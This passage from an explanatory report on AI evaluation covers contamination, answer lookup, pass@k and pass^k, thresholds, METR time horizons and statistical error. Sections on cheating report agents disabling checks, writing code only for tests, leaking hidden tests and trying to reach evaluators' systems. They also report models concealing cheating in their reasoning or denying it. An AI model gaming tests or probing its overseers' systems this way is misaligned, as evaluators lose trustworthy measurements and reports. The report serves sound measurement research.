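New tasks avoid this problem, but their scores are harder to compare with earlier ones. According to Penligent, a security vendor that reproduces OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set built on known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it also tested the model on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, where Astra scored 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain all of the 61 points Astra lost. Still, its perfect score was a poor predictor of its performance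 on new vulnerabilities.

### Looking up the answer

An agent with web access can look up a repair instead of remembering it. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro without being told which had passed. It found that in 63% of the successful attempts the agent had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. The agent usually found the repair on the public web, and sometimes in later project history that the benchmark's builders had left in the test environment.

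Cursor then removed the history, blocked the web except for software packages, and ran the benchmark again. The score fell by about 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved repairs had accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), so, chance aside, Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. The drop only approximates the effect of retrieval, because the block also cut off ordinary documentation and could not remove anything the model remembered.

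The effect differs between models and can change their ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 led the older Opus 4.6 in the open environment, 79.2% to 76.3%, but trailed it in the sealed one, 71.6% to 76.1%. NIST's *Background* treats this as a fairness problem, because an open loophole penalises models that keep to the task.

Closing one loophole may not stop a model from passing without doing the task. The AI developer Poolside removed leftover project history from its test environments, then found further shortcuts in the transcripts. Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that repairing benchmarks alone could not eliminate the deepest of these shortcuts.

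Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the same behaviour in security tests. They ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles in which the player must find a secret string called a *flag*. Competitors have published solutions to many of these puzzles. The models could search the web and were not told to avoid looking up answers. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) showed signs of cheating.

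Cheating probably inflated scores by less than Kouremetis and colleagues calculate. They treat the 26.1% average share of clean passes as the genuine figure, and conclude that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times. But when they added an instruction to solve the challenge legitimately and not search for the solution, that average rose to 36.0%, which suggests that cheating added closer to 5 percentage points than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes without the instruction, 8 of them clean, which they count as an inflation of 2.4 times. With the instruction, it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly. They ran each task only once per condition and estimate that chance can move a model's total by about four tasks, but the rise from 8 to 20 clean passes is well beyond that.

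Marking every looked-up answer as a failure thus assumes that the model could not have solved the task, just as marking every crashed run as a failure does. The lookup leaves this unknown, and the best way to find out is to rerun the task with the answer unavailable.

### Attempts and successes

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs with a language model that reads transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case it found.

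| Benchmark | How the model passed | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code for the tests only | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They are also averages over models that behaved very differently. The 0.2% comes from five cases in roughly 2,500 attempts by five models, and all five cases came from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose own rate was 1%.

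The gap between CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench and the 37.1% that Kouremetis and colleagues found has several causes. CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, while theirs is a share of passes. Their models were newer and had dedicated search tools. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted any pass in which the model searched for the specific challenge, whether or not it found a solution. Rules against cheating can't explain CAISI's figure, though they suggest such rules may have lowered earlier estimates. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench instructions had not forbidden looking up flags either.

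In CAISI's logs, failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, which had no effect because the harness restores them before grading. Such attempts are evidence of how a model behaves, but they don't raise its score.

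The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts in its July 2026 study of five models on security tasks. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating means taking an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

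| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

A model that read the transcripts detected these attempts. AISI checked this detector against cases people had identified, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the detector may have missed some attempts. The rates did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks they depend a good deal on the details of a model's training.

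AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and it states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. Headlines such as *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) are therefore easy to misread as claims about inflated scores. AISI's statement covers only cheating that its reviewers could recognise. AISI expects cheating to become harder to recognise as models improve, and it says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

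Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading transcripts. They did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

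NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured cheating directly by rewriting common benchmark tasks so that no legitimate solution could pass, which made every pass a case of cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios designed to reveal such behaviour. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This spread is a good reason to check each new model instead of assuming last year's rate still applies. A model's rate can't simply be subtracted from its score on another benchmark, because the opportunities to cheat will be different there.

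### Another ability, and whose intent matters

An agent that finds a published repair, recognises that it fits and applies it correctly has shown some skill. Programmers search the web too, and if a library's maintainers have already fixed a bug, finding their repair is often the right approach. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task when an evaluator wants to know how well an agent uses its surroundings. CAISI objects that the first programmer to face a bug can't copy a solution that somebody else will write later. A firm that wants help with new bugs in private code therefore learns little from a pass that depended on retrieval, but a firm that maintains old public software may learn a lot.

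A pass obtained by gaming the grader can also show a different ability from the one the task was meant to test. On CVE-Bench, a model that knocked the server offline by brute force showed that it could take down a server, but not that it could exploit the vulnerability named in the task. In another case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A pass/fail score would count this as an ordinary failure, so anyone worried about autonomous models would learn far more from the transcript.

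An unintentional shortcut weakens a pass as evidence just as much as a deliberate one, because either lets a model without the ability pass. The USACO scaffold that put solutions into the prompts spoiled the measurement, although no model had done anything wrong. Validity therefore depends on the evaluator's intent rather than the model's. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate matter.

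The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as doing the task and tell the model. CAISI found that its rules were sometimes missing and sometimes too broad. For example, its CVE-Bench instructions barred models from looking up further details of the vulnerability, but CAISI thought it reasonable for models to download and study the program's source code, as human researchers do. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its transcript reviewer raised fewer false alarms.

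Clear rules also change what models do. Opus 4.8's cheated passes fell from 11 to none after a short instruction, which suggests that it had been using the search tool for something nobody had ruled out. But misunderstanding can't explain all the cheating. Under the strictest instructions Kouremetis and colleagues tried, which warned of automatic failure, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. The team also recorded seven cases in which a model referred to the rule and then broke it.

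## Thresholds and counting rules

Even when every verdict is correct, the evaluator has to decide how to turn the verdicts into a pass rate. If the model tries each task several times, the evaluator can count the task as passed when at least one attempt passes, or only when every attempt does. If the grader gives marks instead of verdicts, the evaluator has to choose the pass mark. These choices can produce very different pass rates from the same attempts.

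### At least one pass, or nothing but passes

Evaluators who run each task several times mostly use three measures:

- *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt passes, which is the ordinary pass rate.
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.
- *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts pass.

For a task with c passes in n attempts, the estimates are

pass@1 = c / n

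pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. If a model passes two of four attempts at a task, there are six ways to pick a pair of attempts. One pair contains only failures and one contains only passes, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, and pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. The ordinary pass rate for the same four attempts is 50%.

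Putting the observed pass rate straight into the probability formulas, which gives 1 − 0.5² = 75% and 0.5² = 25%, produces biased estimates because it in effect allows the same attempt to be picked twice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows that the estimate of pass@k is too low on average. For pass^k, it is too high. The bias can be large when k is close to n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, uses this method for pass^20 and reports 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model passed all 20 attempts on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

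Chen, Tworek and colleagues scored Codex, an early code-writing model, with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The higher figure applies to a user who can run the hidden tests on all 100 programs and keep one that works, which most users can't do. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests, but 44.5% when the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. So pass@k is a fair forecast only where users can check answers easily and reliably.

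Developers sometimes also treat a high pass@k as a sign of what more training could bring out. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer and has to get it right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. On the online-shop tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%.

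### Two models at 80%

A model that passes each task 80% of the time has the same average pass rate as one that always passes four out of five tasks and always fails the fifth.

| Measure | 80% of the time on every task | Always on four tasks in five |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |

An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell the erratic model from the consistent one. A user who can check results can retry the erratic model when it fails, but retrying doesn't help with the consistent model, so the user has to learn which tasks not to give it.

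Real models fall in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The GPT-4o figures have the same pattern. Its pass^8 was higher than the 2% it would have been with a 61% chance on every task, so it must have passed some tasks almost always.

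Models differ in this respect, so their ranking can depend on the measure used. On the 507 business tasks, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 (93.89%) but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass@1 (58.31%) but second by pass^20 (46.89%).

All of this assumes that repeated attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that they can share conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. If the template suits the model, it raises the success rate of every attempt, and a high pass^k may not last once somebody rewrites the template.

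### Sixteen passes in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google study, measures the gap between best-case and consistent performance on questions that most people find easy. It uses 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The team ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 prompts. From these runs it estimated the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a family, four per prompt, would pass (*family pass@4*) and the chance that all 16 would pass (*family pass^4*).

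The top five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because one pass in 16 is easy to achieve and 16 in a row is very hard. Even the weakest model, with a pass@1 of 68.7%, passes at least once in 98.8% of families. A model with a 97.8% chance of passing on every attempt would pass all 16 only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has that pass@1 but does much better, because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts that it fails almost every time. On single prompts, its pass@4 (97.9%) and pass^4 (97.5%) are nearly equal, so its results on a given prompt rarely vary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far more erratic, at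 83.6% and 52.6%.

A strict rule also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 on family pass^4. Some of the larger gap arises because Kelly and colleagues count refusals to answer as failures, and Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

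These percentages don't describe everyday questions, because the team kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but the team did not measure how consistently they would answer a whole family.

### Where to put the pass mark

When a grader gives marks, the pass rate depends on the cut-off for a pass. If one model scores 74 out of 100 on every task and another scores 90 on half of them and 40 on the rest, a cut-off of 75 gives them pass rates of 0% and 50% respectively. Lowering the cut-off to 70 raises the first model's pass rate to 100% and leaves the second's at 50%.

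*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, sets its cut-off for a pass at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also ranks models by pass^3 at other cut-offs and compares the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 if they agree on every pair of models. Moving the cut-off to 0.70 or 0.80 changes the ranking little (the correlations with the original ranking are 0.89 and 0.93). Moving it to 0.90 lowers the correlation to 0.74, which means that about one pair in eight changes order, if there are no ties.

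The choice of cut-off affects pass rates more than it affects the ranking of models. In the coding benchmarks that an AI agent builds at Meta, a judge model gives scores out of 100, and the cut-off for passing is between 60 and 80. Shahidi and colleagues wanted every model's pass rate to be between 10% and 85%, where differences are easiest to see. On one benchmark, the best model was above 85% with a cut-off of 60. The agent raised the cut-off to 75 and applied it to the stored scores, without the model redoing any work, and the accepted benchmark lists that model at 66%. A pass rate from such a benchmark can help compare models, but it does not estimate the share of patches that Meta's engineers would accept.

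### Jumps that the scoring creates

All-or-nothing scoring can also distort how progress looks over time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks that small models almost never pass and larger models suddenly do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces many of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L digits are right, then the pass rate is roughly p^L. (This treats the digits as independent, which the authors admit is not quite true.) For a five-digit answer:

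| Chance of getting a digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with digits in place of attempts. Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes the pass rate, but raising it from 70% to 90% looks like a sudden leap in ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps in multiplication and addition became steady improvement. With a larger test set, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also produced a jump deliberately. They trained networks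 to compress and reconstruct pictures, and larger networks did steadily better. When they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the improvement looked abrupt.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that abilities never appear suddenly, and several studies suggest that some do. The 2022 paper had already found three tasks on which the jump remained under measures that give partial credit. They weaken this evidence by showing that two of the measures that paper names, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

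*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is harder to dismiss. It tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on two multiple-choice tests, and found that this probability began to rise only after the models' training loss (their error in predicting text) fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, but that measure was the loss on the worst token, so a single bad token still determined the score.

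A sudden jump in a pass rate is weak evidence that the model's ability jumped too. A pass rate near zero is also weak evidence that the model isn't improving, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities, where a long task scored only as pass or fail could hide steady progress until late. All-or-nothing scoring may still be right for other purposes, such as checking an accounting total, where one wrong digit makes the answer useless.

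### The 50% time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is a summary built on another threshold. METR has people with relevant expertise do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve for the chance of a pass on a task that takes a person time t:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

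The 50% threshold is a convention, and a stricter threshold gives much shorter time horizons. METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 2 and half an hour when β is 1. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

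Since one curve has to fit all the tasks, results at one length affect the estimate at another. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because it passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks and that pulled the whole curve down. In a note on the measure's limitations (2026), METR explains that a model that improves on the hardest tasks can also end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

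The estimates grew less certain as the tasks became too easy for the models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's standard scaffold, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

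METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as passes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. Under METR's normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes, behind Claude Mythos. But METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

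As with crashed runs, each treatment rests on a guess about what the model would have done otherwise. Dropping the attempts was especially risky because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three, as a cautious estimate of what the model did within the rules. But it is less useful to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because they need an upper bound on what the model can do and this figure is a poor one.

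METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close to a danger threshold, and it concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, though METR states that it did not change any conclusions in response.

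Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks help with the upper end of the curve, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheated.

### A release rule of 95%

Suppose a company will release a model only if it passes at least 95% of an evaluation set. Whether 95% is a sensible line depends on the cost of mistakes in use. If a right result is worth B, a wrong one costs C, and the model is right with probability p, then using it pays on average when

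p · B > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (B + C).

A pass threshold of 95% suits a job where a wrong result does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a person checks every result and a wrong one wastes only a minute, a much lower threshold would be enough. Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide which measure it applies to. A model that passes 95% of single attempts, with the same chance each time, passes 20 in a row only 36% of the time.

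On a set of 500 tasks, the rule requires 475 passes, so a model with 474 fails. Near that threshold, the result is often a matter of luck. If the tasks are drawn independently from the work the company cares about, the chances of release are as follows.

| True pass rate | If the rule requires 475 passes | If the rule requires 480 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 20% | 3% |
| 95% | 55% | 18% |
| 96% | 89% | 56% |

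With the line at 475, the company releases an inadequate model with a 94% pass rate one time in five, and holds back a good model with a 96% pass rate one time in nine. Raising the line to 480 nearly eliminates bad releases but makes needless delays four times as common. No line avoids both errors, so the company has to weigh the harm from a bad release against the harm from a needless delay. It can also treat results close to the line as undecided and test further.

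Shahidi and colleagues faced the same trade-off in their rule for accepting new benchmarks, which requires stronger models to beat weaker ones by at least 5 percentage points. In simulations with no real difference between the models, at most 1.4% of benchmarks passed within five attempts, compared with 3.3% to 4.9% when the margin was 3 points. But the 5-point margin also rejected a sound grader in a test with only 52 tasks, and the team sends such small samples to a person for review.

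When an evaluation set contains faulty tasks, a high pass threshold can reward the wrong behavior. If 6% of the tasks require details that nobody could infer from the instructions, a model can reach 95% only by remembering some of those details or getting around the tests.

Meeting a threshold is also weaker evidence if someone can adjust the rule after seeing the results. A model with a true pass rate of 94% reaches the 475-pass threshold 20% of the time. If the company applies pass@3 to the evaluation itself, running it three times on fresh tasks and keeping the best result, the chance rises to 49%.

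The adjustment can be an honest mistake. While Meta's agent was building its first benchmark, one model scored 0% because someone had entered its name incorrectly. The agent mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The other models' scores then bunched together, with three pass rates within 1.2 points of each other, but the benchmark still met the rules at the time. The team accepted it and later had to retract the acceptance. The agent now has to check that runs worked before it reads any score, and it may change the pass mark only after trying other repairs. When the team later tested deliberately broken graders, it set the rule for rejecting them before rescoring anything.

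A developer advertising GPT-5.6 Sol would have preferred the 270-hour figure, while one trying to show that the model was safe would have preferred 11.3 hours. METR set its rule beforehand, so it could not be accused of choosing the answer. It also published the other two figures, which let readers see how much the answer depended on the rule.

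## Statistical uncertainty when the evaluation set is fixed

A pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks has two margins of error, depending on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes a model's benchmark accuracy, on exactly these tasks, from its generalised accuracy, on all the tasks that could have gone into such a set. The same pass rate estimates both. Chance variation in the model's attempts makes both estimates uncertain, and chance in the selection of tasks adds uncertainty only to the estimate of generalised accuracy.

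### How far repeated runs help

Write pᵢ for the chance that the model passes task i in a single attempt. If the evaluator makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the pass rate is

W / (nK) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, and

(B + W/K) / n as an estimate of generalised accuracy.

W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. B is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. As K grows, the variance for benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero, but the variance for generalised accuracy shrinks only to B/n. The evaluator needs more tasks to reduce it further.

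With one attempt per task, B + W equals the pass rate times the fail rate. For 500 independent tasks and a pass rate of 80%, that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) is √(0.16 / 500), or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points.

If a model has an 80% chance of passing every task, B is zero, and more runs keep shrinking both margins. If it instead always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, W is zero. One run then gives its benchmark accuracy exactly, but more runs don't reduce the 3.5-point margin for generalised accuracy.

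The usual formula therefore suits generalised accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's summary of AI 800-3, points out that the formula makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The benefit of extra runs can fade quickly. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic considers tasks whose pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice B. A second attempt at each task then removes a third of the variance and four attempts in total remove half, but no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. He also warns against counting repeated answers as extra questions. An evaluator who treated five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 tasks would report a standard error of 0.8 points at a pass rate of 80%, even for the consistent model, whose real standard error is still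 1.8 points.

### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

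The highest and lowest of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation better indicates how far off a single score might be. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 differed about as much as runs at the usual settings, even though a model at temperature 0 should always pick the most probable token and so give identical results. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with one of the scaffolds, scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. The software that runs a model rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how it groups requests. These differences can change which token the model picks, and a single changed token can change everything after it.

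In two of these runs, Qwen's reasoning about a Django task was the same for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Lowering the temperature can also change the ability under test. The coding model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature with one scaffold but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller also objects that lowering the temperature can turn variation between attempts, which more runs would average out, into variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of getting one true/false question right and a 40% chance on another, at temperature 0 it always gets the first right and the second wrong.

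Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median standard deviation, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement in benchmark accuracy, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to estimating noise only from repeated runs, because this leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. Nine runs could therefore show that an agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better on others.

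The study's figures allow a rough split between the two kinds of luck. Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, averaged 63.5% with the simpler scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. For a single run, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.15 points for its generalised accuracy. Differences between runs account for only about a quarter of the variance behind that error (1.1² / 2.15² = 0.26), so averaging unlimited runs would lower the standard error only to about 1.9 points.

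### Tasks that come in groups

The calculation that gives 1.8 points for a score of 80% treats the tasks as independent. Many evaluation sets contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so a group of related questions gives less information about the model than the same number of unrelated ones.

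Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the simple standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks i and j that share a group. When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. He calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

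| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The clustered standard error on DROP is about three times the simple one. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

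The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a dozen projects. Clustering multiplies the variance of the pass rate by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each project, assumed equal, and ρ is the correlation between any two results from the same project. If ρ were only 0.05, the variance would triple, and the margin of error at a pass rate of 80% would grow from 3.5 points to about 6. That value of ρ is illustrative, not measured, and the formula for clustered standard errors is unreliable with so few groups. The adjustment matters only for generalising to other projects. If the aim is to predict performance on more bugs from the same dozen, the projects can be treated as fixed, and the smaller margin may be adequate.

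### Comparing models on the same tasks

Evaluators often care less about a score than about which of two models is better. If both models attempted the same tasks, a *paired* comparison looks at the difference on each task. Tasks that both pass or both fail tell the evaluator nothing about which is better, and luck in the choice of easy or hard tasks largely cancels. For pass/fail results,

SE of the gap = √((d − g²) / n),

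where d is the share of tasks on which the models disagree and g is the gap between their pass rates.

If two models pass 80% and 77% of the same 500 tasks, an evaluator who treats the two sets of results as independent gets a margin of error of 5.1 points around the 3-point gap, which is too wide to show which model is better. A paired analysis compares the models task by task. If they disagree on only 35 tasks, and the better one passes 25 of them, the paired margin is 2.3 points and the lead is statistically significant. If they disagree on 85 tasks, split 50 to 35, the margin is 3.6 points and the lead is not significant. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the task-by-task results to know whether the lead is significant.

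Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the paired gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. Readers who have only the percentages can use this as a rule of thumb. At 80% on 500 tasks, a lead has to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, two models near 50% typically have to be 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator neither pairs results by problem nor averages over repeated runs. Either technique alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. The combination is most useful for comparing two versions of one model, because the same tasks are hard for both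 and their results differ mainly by chance in each run.

An evaluator can also calculate beforehand how many tasks a comparison needs. In Miller's example, if two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and don't vary between runs, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198. With that many questions and a plausible amount of variation between runs, the smallest gap an evaluator could detect 80% of the time is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Many published gaps between leading models are smaller.

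The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added, and some gaps will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models. With uncorrected tests at the 5% level, at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The paper also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 gaps were significant before a correction for multiple comparisons, and three were significant after it. Pairing made little difference there, so ignoring it isn't always the main problem.

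Even a large evaluation set can be too small to separate models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-analysed a published ranking of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction. Three is an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps, because the analysis had only total scores and couldn't pair the models' answers to each question.

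### Modelling the difficulty of each task

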